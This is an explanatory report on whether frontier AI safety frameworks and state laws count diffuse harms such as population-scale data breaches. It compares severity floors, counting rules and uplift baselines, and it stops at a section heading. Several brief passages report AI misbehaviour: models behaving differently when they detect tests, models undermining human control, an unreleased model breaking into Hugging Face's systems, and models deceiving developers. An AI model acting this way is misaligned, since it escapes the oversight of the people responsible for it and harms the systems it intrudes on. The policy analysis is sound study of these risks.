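# Whether frontier AI capability thresholds count diffuse mass harms such as population-scale data breaches

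## Capability thresholds and diffuse harms: what the terms mean

Capability thresholds are levels of ability, set in advance, at which an AI developer treats a model as dangerous enough to need stronger protection. Developers publish them in safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most advanced models. Most thresholds concern catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid, which developers measure in mass deaths or very large financial losses.

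AI can also cause diffuse harm, in which many people each lose a little. Suppose a criminal group uses a model to break into a national health insurer and copies the records of 100 million people. Nobody dies that day. Most victims lose a few dollars or an afternoon on the phone to their bank, and some never notice. At an average of $10 each, the total loss is $1 billion. Whether a model that makes such thefts easier would cross a capability threshold depends on which harms the framework covers and how it adds them up.

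### How a threshold works

"Frontier" AI refers to general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones available, so a model can stop being a frontier model when a better one appears. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed figure for a model's size or training, and lets the boundary shift with the tools and permissions a model has. This matters for data theft because a model that can run code on the open internet poses a different risk from the same model in a chat window.

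Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe safety frameworks as typically a set of if-then commitments: if a model reaches a stated level of ability, then the developer takes stated measures. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey of practice from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, fills in most of the procedure, which runs roughly like this:

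1. Analysts build a threat model, an account of who might use an AI model to do what. They may start from a disaster, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and work back to the tasks an attacker would need help with. Or they start from what the model can do and project forward.
2. From the threat model they derive a capability threshold: the ability that would make the scenario feasible. One example from Meta is PhD-level proficiency in biology, for a scenario that ends in a biological weapon.
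3. Evaluators test the model. They use standard question sets, red teams (testers who play the attacker) and sometimes uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who have only, say, a search engine.
4. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, such as refusals, monitoring, identity checks on customers and tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need in order to copy it.
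5. The developer decides whether to release the model, by asking whether the risk that remains with the safeguards in place is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer restricts the model or pauses work on it.

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold, and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. Testing is the weak point of this procedure, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in each.

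Analysts consider harm mainly at the first step of this procedure. If they start from a market crash, nobody has a reason to test whether a model can quietly copy customer records, or to ask at the release stage how much of that copying the safeguards would stop. A monitor that catches intrusions into a power grid will probably also catch some intrusions into an insurer. But that protection is incidental, so a developer could remove it without breaking any commitment about data theft.

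### Compute, risk and capability thresholds

A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and US Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites both figures as regulators' proxies for capability. Outsiders can check training compute fairly easily, but it is only loosely connected to harm, and the connection weakens as better algorithms get more capability from less compute. Experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) disagreed about what role compute thresholds should play, but widely agreed that nobody should rely on them alone to judge whether a system's risks are unacceptable.

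A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and size of a harm, whatever the model's abilities. Older industries have such thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. AI safety frameworks typically contain no such numbers.

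A capability threshold specifies something a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the example of a system that can give clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Capability thresholds are the most common type, and the Forum defends them as a compromise because capabilities are more directly related to danger than a count of computing operations is, and evaluators can measure them more easily than the probability of a disaster.

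The compromise works against the insurer's customers. A risk threshold could in principle cover any harm that someone can estimate, including ten thousand small thefts. A capability threshold uses a model's abilities as a proxy for harm, so it covers only the harms considered in the threat model behind it. Ziosi and colleagues argue that such criteria are poorly suited to risks that a model's performance alone does not reveal, such as risks to fundamental rights. For example, testing the model alone can show that it finds software flaws, but not how many people stop writing freely because they suspect a machine is reading their messages.

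The Forum objects to risk thresholds because AI lacks the historical data that aviation has. This objection is fair for engineered pandemics but weaker for cybercrime, which happens every day. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to turn company thresholds into estimates of yearly harm. They could build a rough model for cyberattacks, though many of its inputs were their own illustrative guesses. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any number. Cybercrime, the more familiar and dispersed harm, may therefore be easier to quantify, even if safety frameworks were built around biological weapons.

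### The Seoul commitments

The first frameworks appeared in late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published a primer on such frameworks around the same time. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung and Zhipu.ai, had agreed to a set of voluntary commitments, which included publishing frameworks of this kind. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the update history of the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

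The full wording is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy in a collection of AI policy documents. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" and to set thresholds at which such risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced them. Signatories also agreed to explain how they chose the thresholds, to give specific examples of intolerable situations, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if no measures could keep its risks below the thresholds. They may define thresholds by capability, estimates of risk, deployment context or other factors, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has breached them.

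The drafters did not define "severe" or give a rule for adding harms together. In a separate list of good practices, they said companies should prioritise research on societal risks. A company could therefore keep its promise whether it set thresholds only for weapons of mass destruction or included one for mass data theft.

At the same summit, the governments of 27 nations also agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Its example of a severe risk was AI helping to build biological and chemical weapons.

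### What makes a harm diffuse

Diffuse harm is spread across many people, places, or months, so each share may be small while the total is large. Four quantities matter: the number of victims, the severity for each victim, the spread over time, and the number of incidents that cause the harm. They can vary independently, and a rule that handles one well may fail on another.

The arithmetic of expected harm shows why the number of incidents deserves its own place. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm for each route of attack as

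expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success.

One attempt a year to steal a national database, with a 10% chance of success and $10 billion at stake, would have an expected harm of $1 billion a year. So would 100,000 attempts a year to steal from dentists' offices and small shops, each with a 10% chance of success and $100,000 at stake. Under a rule that counts only single incidents that do at least $1 billion of damage, the database theft would count if it succeeded, but the thefts from dentists and shops would never count, however many there were.

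Four cases come out of these dimensions.

| Case | Number of victims | Severity per victim | Spread over time | Number of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One huge breach | Tens of millions or more | Small for most | Theft in days or weeks, misuse of the data for years | One |
| Many small breaches | Large only in total | Usually small | Months or years | Hundreds or thousands |
| Gradual privacy loss without a breach | Up to a whole population | Small at any moment, hard to price | Years | Often none that anyone can point to |
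| Harm concentrated on a vulnerable group | Few, relative to the population | Severe | Any | One or many |

The theft from the insurer is a population-scale breach, meaning one that exposes personal data on a large share of a country's people or on tens of millions of them. Although its victims are scattered, it is a single event, so there is at least something to measure under a rule designed for disasters.

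Many small breaches might together expose as many records as one large breach. The relevant measure is then the aggregate harm, which is the total from all the incidents over a stated period. That total is hard to calculate when a thousand clinics each report a minor theft and none of them knows that the same tool was behind the others.

People can lose privacy gradually without any theft or leak of data. A model might infer a person's illness from years of public posts, or let an employer read every message its staff send when it previously had time to read only a sample. Such harm may not happen on any particular day.

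The word "diffuse" doesn't fit harm concentrated on a vulnerable group well, since the victims are few and each may suffer a great deal. It belongs in the comparison because its total is small, so rules based on total harm can miss it too. One breach can also cause both kinds of harm. A few thousand of the insurer's 100 million records might hold the new address of someone hiding from a violent partner, and an average loss of $10 a person would reflect almost nothing of what happened to them.

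### Systemic and accumulative risk

People often call diffuse harms "systemic risks", but that term has two nearly opposite meanings. Bengio and colleagues use it for risks that arise from the way AI changes behaviour, organisations or social structures, rather than directly from what a model can do, and they include effects on labour markets and human autonomy. The EU AI Act uses it for risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. "Diffuse" describes how a harm is spread across people, whatever its cause. The insurer theft is diffuse, but Bengio and colleagues would class it as malicious use rather than systemic risk. Gradual privacy loss could easily be both diffuse and systemic.

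Accumulative risk is a more closely related idea. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI might cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. In the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system acting against humanity. Kasirzadeh considers this the conventional view and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who understands catastrophe as "a single decisive event" and excludes combinations of events that are bad in sum. In the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and interact, weakening institutions and markets until a modest shock causes an unrecoverable collapse. Kasirzadeh compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor.

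Kasirzadeh illustrates the argument with a thought experiment that includes data breaches. It is set in 2040, in a world full of connected household devices. Criminals break into these devices, and breaches that first looked isolated turn out to be part of a pattern. Meanwhile, manipulation, surveillance and mass unemployment also weaken the society. The thought experiment shows that such a path is coherent, but Kasirzadeh does not address how probable it is or where the critical points would lie.

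Accumulative risk requires small harms to reinforce one another and end in collapse, while diffuse harm only requires them to add up. A hundred million small losses could be worth preventing even if society absorbs every one of them, so someone who finds the 2040 scenario far-fetched can still think that thresholds should count mass data theft. But if Kasirzadeh is right, adding up the losses understates the harm, because the thousandth breach may do more damage than the first.

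### The four tests

A harm that triggers no threshold can still meet other controls. Developers have usage policies, rules on what customers may do with a model, and they frequently close the accounts of people they catch committing crimes. But a usage policy works on customers after release. Only the thresholds commit a developer to stronger safeguards, or to holding a model back, because of what the model can do. For a harm to set that machinery in motion, it generally has to pass four tests:

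- Is it in a domain that the framework lists?
- Is it large enough to reach the severity floor?
- Does the counting rule let separate incidents add up?
- Does the model add enough uplift?

Frontier AI frameworks list few risk domains. The Frontier Model Forum finds emerging consensus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyber threats, and dangerous autonomous behaviour by AI systems. A minority of frameworks also cover other harms, such as unlawful discrimination at scale. Bengio and colleagues observe that unlawful surveillance gets less emphasis. Their report dropped privacy and bias from its scope in 2026 to concentrate on risks at the frontier of capability. A theft of records can fall under cyber threats, but gradual privacy loss without a break-in usually falls outside every listed domain.

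Part of the reason is that the Forum uses a set of features to decide which risks belong in a framework. One is that the impact could be instantaneous or potentially irreversible. Slow loss of privacy is not instantaneous, but it can be irreversible, since nobody can take back a medical history once copies are circulating.

The severity floor is the smallest harm that a framework or law treats as severe or catastrophic, and there is no standard figure for it. The Forum describes it as severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. It cites the UK's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds. New laws in California and New York set the floor at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. At an assumed loss of $10 per person, the insurer theft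 is right at the state laws' dollar threshold and at a tenth or less of the Forum's figure. At $30 per person, it is well above the state threshold, so the classification can depend on a guess about what a stolen record costs its owner. It also depends heavily on whether the floor counts lost time and distress as damage.

The counting rule determines whether harms from separate incidents can be added together to reach the floor. Some definitions contain a single-incident clause, which counts harm only if it arises from one incident. Anterola and colleagues point out that the California law measures property damage this way and not as an annual total. Under such a clause, one huge breach can reach the floor, but a thousand small ones can't, even if they expose the same people to the same losses.

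Uplift is the extra harm that someone can do with a model, compared with what they could do without it. The Forum wants frameworks to concentrate on models that create heightened risk, rather than ones that merely match existing tools such as search engines. Data theft is harder to count as uplift because criminals already steal records in bulk without much help. A model that brings a nerve agent within an amateur's reach gives that person a new ability, while one that lets a gang rob five hundred clinics instead of fifty only increases the scale of what the gang can already do. A test for new abilities can miss that increase, even though it is tenfold on the expected-harm formula.

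The result also depends on what evaluators compare the model with. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), evaluators under most frameworks assess how far a model "uniquely" enables a harm by comparing it with existing AI models rather than with people working without AI. This baseline rises with every release. The Frontier Model Forum warns of "risk creep", in which several models each add a little risk without crossing a threshold, and the increases compound. If five successive models each raised the yearly yield of data theft by 10%, the total would rise by about 61%, but each of the five developers could truthfully report a small marginal effect.

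## How company frameworks define the harm that triggers safeguards

METR counted twelve AI developers with published safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison made when Anthropic's policy was at version 2.2. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the first three companies to adopt one, and their current frameworks define the harm that triggers safeguards differently. OpenAI gives figures for deaths and dollar losses, Google DeepMind uses the word "severe" without defining it, and Anthropic relies on the plain meaning of "catastrophic".

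### Which versions are in force

Companies revise these documents often, so a quotation can go out of date within months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between February and July 2026 and reached version 3.4 on 8 July. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April, which the company's *Frontier safety* web page still listed as the newest version in late July.

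OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has been at version 2 since 15 April 2025, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting it. OpenAI is doing so because one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and a separate model, Astra, appeared to be near the framework's highest threshold for cyberattacks. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach than the current framework.

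OpenAI has nevertheless kept using version 2. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it applied version 2's cyber threshold when it declared Astra its first model at the top level. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety document published on 17 November, still has a chapter for each of version 2's three risk categories.

OpenAI's new framework may not change which harms count. In its August announcement, OpenAI described better monitoring, alignment and containment of models during training, and said the framework would bring these safeguards together. It did not mention lowering the severity threshold or adding up harm differently.

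### The texts compared

The table compares the three frameworks on the four tests: domain, severity floor, counting rule and uplift.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version and date | Preparedness Framework 2, 15 April 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, 8 July 2026 |
| Domains | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
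| Severity floor | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars | "Severe" harm, with no figure; a lower "significant" tier in some domains | The most severe potential harms, such as existential threats, with no figure |
| Counting rule | No single-incident clause and no period of time | Expected harm, with no period of time | No single-incident clause and no period of time |
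| Baseline for uplift | Tools available in about 2021 | A world without generative AI | For new kinds of weapon, the best AI models of 2023 |

None of the three companies lists privacy, surveillance or discrimination as a domain, although the format allows it and some frameworks in the Frontier Model Forum's survey cover discrimination. The main obstacles to counting diffuse harm in the three companies' texts are the list of domains, the high minimum level of harm and the criteria for choosing risks. None of the three uses a single-incident clause like the one in the California law.

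### OpenAI's figures and its five criteria

OpenAI sets its severity floor in a footnote. The dollar floor is more than a hundred times the $1 billion in the California and New York laws. If each of the world's roughly eight billion people lost $10, the total of $80 billion would still fall below it. The gap for deaths and injuries is smaller, but still at least twentyfold.

The same footnote explains this high bar. OpenAI has other safety measures for harms below this level, and it wants the most severe risks to "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". This argument has some force, because evaluators have limited time before a release, and a team that must also test for credit card fraud may do a worse job on biological weapons. But it supports ranking harms by size, which is no reason to rank a $300 billion loss lower because it is made up of many small losses. The footnote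 also doesn't require the damage to come from one event or occur within one year.

The criteria for choosing which risks to track exclude more than the footnote does. OpenAI drew partly on Meta's framework for them, and a risk must meet all five:

1. **Plausible.** Analysts can identify a causal path from the AI capability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** Evaluators have, or can build, tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
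3. **Severe.** At least one plausible scenario ends above the severity floor.
4. **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker using the tools of about 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the severe harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

Gradual harms do not easily meet the requirement that a risk be measurable. An evaluator can test whether a model finds the flaw in a piece of software, but no comparable test would show how much privacy a country will lose over ten years, because that depends on who buys the model, what data they hold and what the law allows them to do with it.

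OpenAI's wording allows ordinary crime to count as "net new." An outcome can be new because of its scale or its cost, even if criminals have done the same thing before on a smaller scale. For example, a gang that robs five hundred clinics when it could previously rob only fifty has arguably done something net new.

The fifth criterion excludes diffuse harm more than any other. Harm that arrives in thousands of separate incidents over several years is not instantaneous, so it can qualify only by being irremediable. Usually some remedy exists, since companies can fix software, banks can refund customers and the police can make arrests between incidents. OpenAI does not explain how good a remedy has to be, such as whether a refund counts if it takes six months and the victim has missed rent in the meantime. On a strict reading, almost any harm that leaves time for a response would fail the criterion,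 including harms that society could remedy but in practice doesn't.

In 2025, OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in version 2 of its framework, saying that such risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". In the first version, the category's highest level described content convincing enough to make almost anyone act on a belief. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejects OpenAI's explanation in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He grants that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society as a whole, but he doesn't think this relieves OpenAI of responsibility for what its models can do.

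Persuasion is a useful case because its harm is so dispersed. A model might shift millions of people's views a little, one conversation at a time, with no single moment of disaster and no quick or certain remedy. OpenAI has no full threshold for persuasion. It could have made persuasion a research category, which covers capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria for a full threshold. OpenAI puts nuclear and radiological threats in that category.

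One of OpenAI's existing research categories does add small harms together. It covers AI systems that can survive, copy themselves and acquire resources without human help, and it includes the ability to commit illegal acts that "collectively constitute causing severe harm". OpenAI therefore considered that many crimes could add up to one severe harm, but it applied this idea to crimes committed by an AI system, whether on instructions or on its own initiative. It did not write a similar clause for thousands of human criminals who each use the same model.

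### More of an old crime

OpenAI also considers volume in its cybersecurity category, which has two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, called High, if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It can do so by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI says the associated risk is that automation and a greater volume of existing kinds of attack would upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

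This is the closest that OpenAI comes to a threshold for diffuse harm. A model that helped attackers break into more insurers, clinics and shops would fit the description well, even if it invented no new methods of attack. OpenAI has applied the threshold to released models since February 2026, treating them as High in cybersecurity and adding safeguards against misuse.

The higher threshold, Critical, depends on how difficult the attacks a model can carry out are. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new strategies against hardened targets from a single high-level instruction. OpenAI considers novel attacks the most serious threat because they are scarce and hard to predict.

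The general definitions of the two levels work the same way. High capabilities significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, while Critical ones open a route with no ready precedent. A model that multiplied data theft a hundredfold using familiar techniques could therefore be High, but no increase in scale alone would make it Critical. A High model needs safeguards against misuse before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI's table calls for a halt to development until the company has specified adequate ones.

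There is a reasonable case for this ordering, because defenders already know how to stop familiar attacks, at least in principle, and can't patch a flaw they don't know about. But small organisations often fail to apply existing patches, so a known technique can do as much damage as a new one to, for example, a dentist's office with old software.

### Google DeepMind's two tiers

Google DeepMind uses two kinds of capability threshold. Critical Capability Levels mark the point at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set them, analysts identify the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to follow those paths. Tracked Capability Levels, which the company introduced in version 3.1 of its framework, are lower thresholds for harm that is "significant but not severe".

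The framework's glossary explains critical levels in terms of severe harm and tracked levels in terms of significant harm, but gives no number of deaths, sum of money or example to show where one ends and the other begins. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a theft that costs 100 million people $10 each is severe, significant or neither, and Google DeepMind's own staff decide. The outside review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the tracked levels but criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders. Undefined harm terms increase this reliance, because even a perfect test of a model's capabilities wouldn't settle how much harm is enough to reach either level.

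Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model reaches the critical level for cyberattacks if it gives enough uplift with "high impact" attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm depends on the number of attempts, so frequent small attacks could in principle add up to a severe total. This wording comes close to requiring that harms be added together, which OpenAI's footnote allows only because it doesn't address the question.

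The words "high impact" suggest the opposite, though. Google DeepMind doesn't define the phrase. If it describes the attacks as a group, the whole $1 billion in expected annual harm from the attempts on dentists' offices and small shops in the earlier example counts toward the threshold. If each attack must have a high impact by itself, probably none of that harm counts.

### A missing level for cyberattacks

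Google DeepMind's lower tier could have caught diffuse cyber harm, but it has no tracked level for cyberattacks or manipulation. The tier does cover weapons and misalignment. A model reaches the tracked level for weapons if it creates a material risk of attacks with significant consequences. The level for misalignment depends on whether a model is aware enough of its situation, and stealthy enough, to undermine human control.

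This leaves a gap in Google DeepMind's reasoning about release. Under its rules, a model that reaches none of the levels poses an acceptable risk, because it should lack the capabilities to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm. The inference works for biological weapons, where evaluators look for the capabilities that could lead to significant harm and pass a model that lacks them.

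For cyberattacks, evaluators compare the model only with the severe level. A model just below that level might contribute a great deal to significant harm without reaching any threshold. Under the framework, it would still count as acceptable, on the assumption that it should be incapable of such a contribution, even though Google has set no level for it. Google also applies other safety practices to its models, and these may well include measures against ordinary hacking, but the framework itself wouldn't require them.

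Google DeepMind does not explain why cyber has no lower tier, saying only that it may add tracked levels as its threat modelling develops. One possible reason is that ordinary cybercrime is so common that nearly every capable model would cross a lower level immediately. Such a threshold wouldn't help a company decide which models need extra care, but it could still set a minimum standard of protection for all of them, which might be more useful for a harm that comes mostly from everyday use.

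Frequency matters at a later stage. Once a model has reached a threshold, Google DeepMind decides whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable, partly by considering how often related incidents have happened and how bad they were. Safeguards need to be stronger when attempted misuse has been frequent. Cybercrime is constant, so it would weigh heavily in this assessment. But the assessment covers only models that have already reached a threshold, so Google DeepMind considers the evidence about everyday crime after the decision it could most usefully inform.

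### Slow harm without exclusion

Google DeepMind's framework covers manipulation, the kind of risk that OpenAI dropped. Its manipulation level applies to a model that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in certain high-stakes contexts, with expected harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory and warns that it may change a lot. Still, a framework designed for severe risks includes a threshold for harm that builds up over many conversations.

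The two companies also treat speed differently. OpenAI tracks a harm only if it is instantaneous or irremediable. Google DeepMind still tracks manipulation, though it acknowledges that the harm would develop more slowly than others and that society could defend itself. It uses these facts to argue against very costly security for the model's weights. In version 3.1, it recommends the same security level for manipulation as for weapons and cyberattacks, a standard meant to protect against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

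Google DeepMind's approach seems better suited to diffuse harm. When harm develops slowly, there is more time to notice and correct it, which is a good reason to choose cheaper safeguards. It is a weaker reason to stop measuring the harm, since a slow harm that nobody measures can go uncorrected for years. However, the manipulation level does not show that such measurement works. A threshold based on changes in belief across a population is much harder to test than one based on finding a software flaw, and the company describes research on the subject as nascent.

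### Anthropic's plain meaning of catastrophe

Anthropic defines catastrophic risk in a footnote as the risk of the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, such as "existential threats or ...". It deliberately avoids the definitions in laws such as California's, which it addresses in separate compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) likewise addresses its legal duties in a Frontier Governance Framework, which is based on its Preparedness Framework.

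Anthropic's floor is probably the highest of the three, although it has no number. A loss of $300 billion would be severe harm under OpenAI's definition, but it would hardly be the fundamental destabilisation of global systems that Anthropic describes. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapon, Anthropic adds a comparison to events with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19.

That comparison shows that the company doesn't limit catastrophe to sudden events. The pandemic harmed billions of people over several years, and most of them suffered something much less serious than death. Kasirzadeh's accumulative collapse, in which small disruptions weaken a society until it fails, would also be an existential threat in the ordinary sense. Anthropic's definition can therefore include harm that builds up gradually, as long as the end result is terrible enough, but it excludes harm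 that stays bearable, no matter how many people it affects.

The thresholds are narrower than the definition. Anthropic's table covers four situations:

- AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons.
- AI that can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need in order to develop new ones.
- AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage which makes a later global catastrophe more likely.
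- AI that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams in important fields, such as weapons development or AI itself.

The table of capability thresholds has no separate row for cyberattacks. The row on automated research could cover some of them, because Anthropic recommends that a developer whose model reaches that threshold show that no user, even one backed by a powerful state, becomes significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. The recommendation is not limited to particular weapons, so it would presumably cover an attack that brought down the world's payment systems, but it would not cover the theft of 100 million medical records. A model could become very good at such thefts without reaching any threshold in the table. Anthropic could still discuss cybercrime in its new Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, though the thresholds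 don't require it to.

Unlike the usual capability threshold, the row on sabotage in Anthropic's "Capability or usage threshold" column depends partly on use, meaning how much people rely on a system and how many sensitive assets it can reach. Many diffuse harms also depend on use. A model that reads employees' messages is a minor problem in one office but a much larger one in a hundred thousand, even though its capabilities are the same. Anthropic has so far applied this kind of threshold only to sabotage that could lead to a global catastrophe.

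### What a threshold now triggers at Anthropic

A new row for data theft would also achieve less at Anthropic than it would have a year earlier. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had promised from the start to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level.

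Since version 3.0, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the industry. It no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't, although some of its commitments apply when it can be confident that competitors are doing the same. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.

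The argument is stronger for common harms than for rare ones. One company's restraint could make a real difference to how many people get help designing a new pathogen, because few models can provide it. But many models can write a convincing phishing message, so a criminal refused by one company can go to another or download a model that anyone can run. On this view, a company that adopted a strict threshold for everyday crime would lose customers and prevent little crime.

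If the best models are much better at navigating an insurer's network, restricting them slows the most damaging thefts, even if weaker models remain available. How much it slows them depends on the gap between the best models and the rest, which a company could estimate. None of the three frameworks calls for this estimate for ordinary data theft.

### Fixed and moving baselines

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* found that most frameworks measure uplift against a rising baseline, which the three texts largely avoid. OpenAI asks whether an outcome was possible with the tools of about 2021. Google DeepMind compares the added harm from misuse with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic uses 2023 models as the baseline for its threshold on new weapons.

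A fixed baseline matters when harm grows in small steps. In the earlier example of five successive models, an evaluator who compares the fifth with the original starting point sees the full 61% rise in data theft, not just the last 10%. On this test, at least, gradual increases can add up under OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's rules.

Google DeepMind partly undoes this at a later step. When it decides whether a model that has reached a threshold is safe enough to release, it considers what other public models can do. If a competitor's model is similarly capable and has weak safeguards, Google DeepMind reasons that its own release adds little risk. It may also accept weaker security for the model's weights on similar grounds. This is sensible for a single decision, since withholding a model does little good if an equivalent is already public. But if several companies reason this way about each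 other, the supply of capable, lightly protected models keeps growing even though each release seems to add little risk.

### Measures outside the thresholds

All three companies anticipate the criticism that their frameworks are too narrow and respond by citing their other work. OpenAI points to its wider set of safety measures, Google DeepMind to Google's other practices for responsible AI, and Anthropic to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. Anthropic adds that it wants to keep its framework focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most.

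A company can act on a harm that its thresholds ignore. After its model broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It later stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The evidence about Astra contributed to the slowdown, but the first pause was a response to the break-in, which presumably caused far less than hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

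The episode is evidence that a high severity floor doesn't stop a company from taking expensive precautions over a smaller harm. It is weaker evidence about diffuse harm, because the attacker was OpenAI's own model, the victim was well known in the industry, and the incident raised the possibility that the company could lose control of its systems. If customers used a model to steal from five hundred clinics, the company might never learn of most of the thefts, and no single one would give it much reason to stop training.

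## How laws count harm: single incidents, totals and rights

California and New York have passed laws with a single-incident clause, which the voluntary frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic lack. The European Union's AI Act has no such clause and no minimum number of deaths or dollars, and it includes fundamental rights among the things a model can put at risk. A large developer operating in all three places must comply with all of these laws, and OpenAI tries to do most of that with one document.

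### California's definition

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and imposes its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk". Developers set their own thresholds, but the law defines "catastrophic risk".

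In the enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a catastrophic risk has four parts:

1. The risk is foreseeable and material, and the developer's work on the model or release of it would materially contribute to the harm.
2. More than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or the damage to property or loss of it exceeds $1 billion.
3. The harm arises from a single incident.
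4. In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts with no meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft.

Anterola and colleagues discuss the single-incident clause as a rule about property damage, but it probably covers deaths and injuries too. The list of model conduct is attached to the words "single incident", so if those words applied only to property, 51 deaths would count regardless of what the model had done. The legislature can hardly have intended that.

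The definition also determines what developers must report. They have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", which includes any harm that results from a catastrophic risk. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model also count, but only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer outside a test counts if it materially increases catastrophic risk. If a model stole a million medical records, nobody was physically hurt and the loss stayed below $1 billion, the developer would usually not have to report it under this law. From 2027, the Office will publish a yearly report with aggregated information about the incidents it reviews, so California will add together only harms that have each qualified on their own.

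### When a person directs the attack

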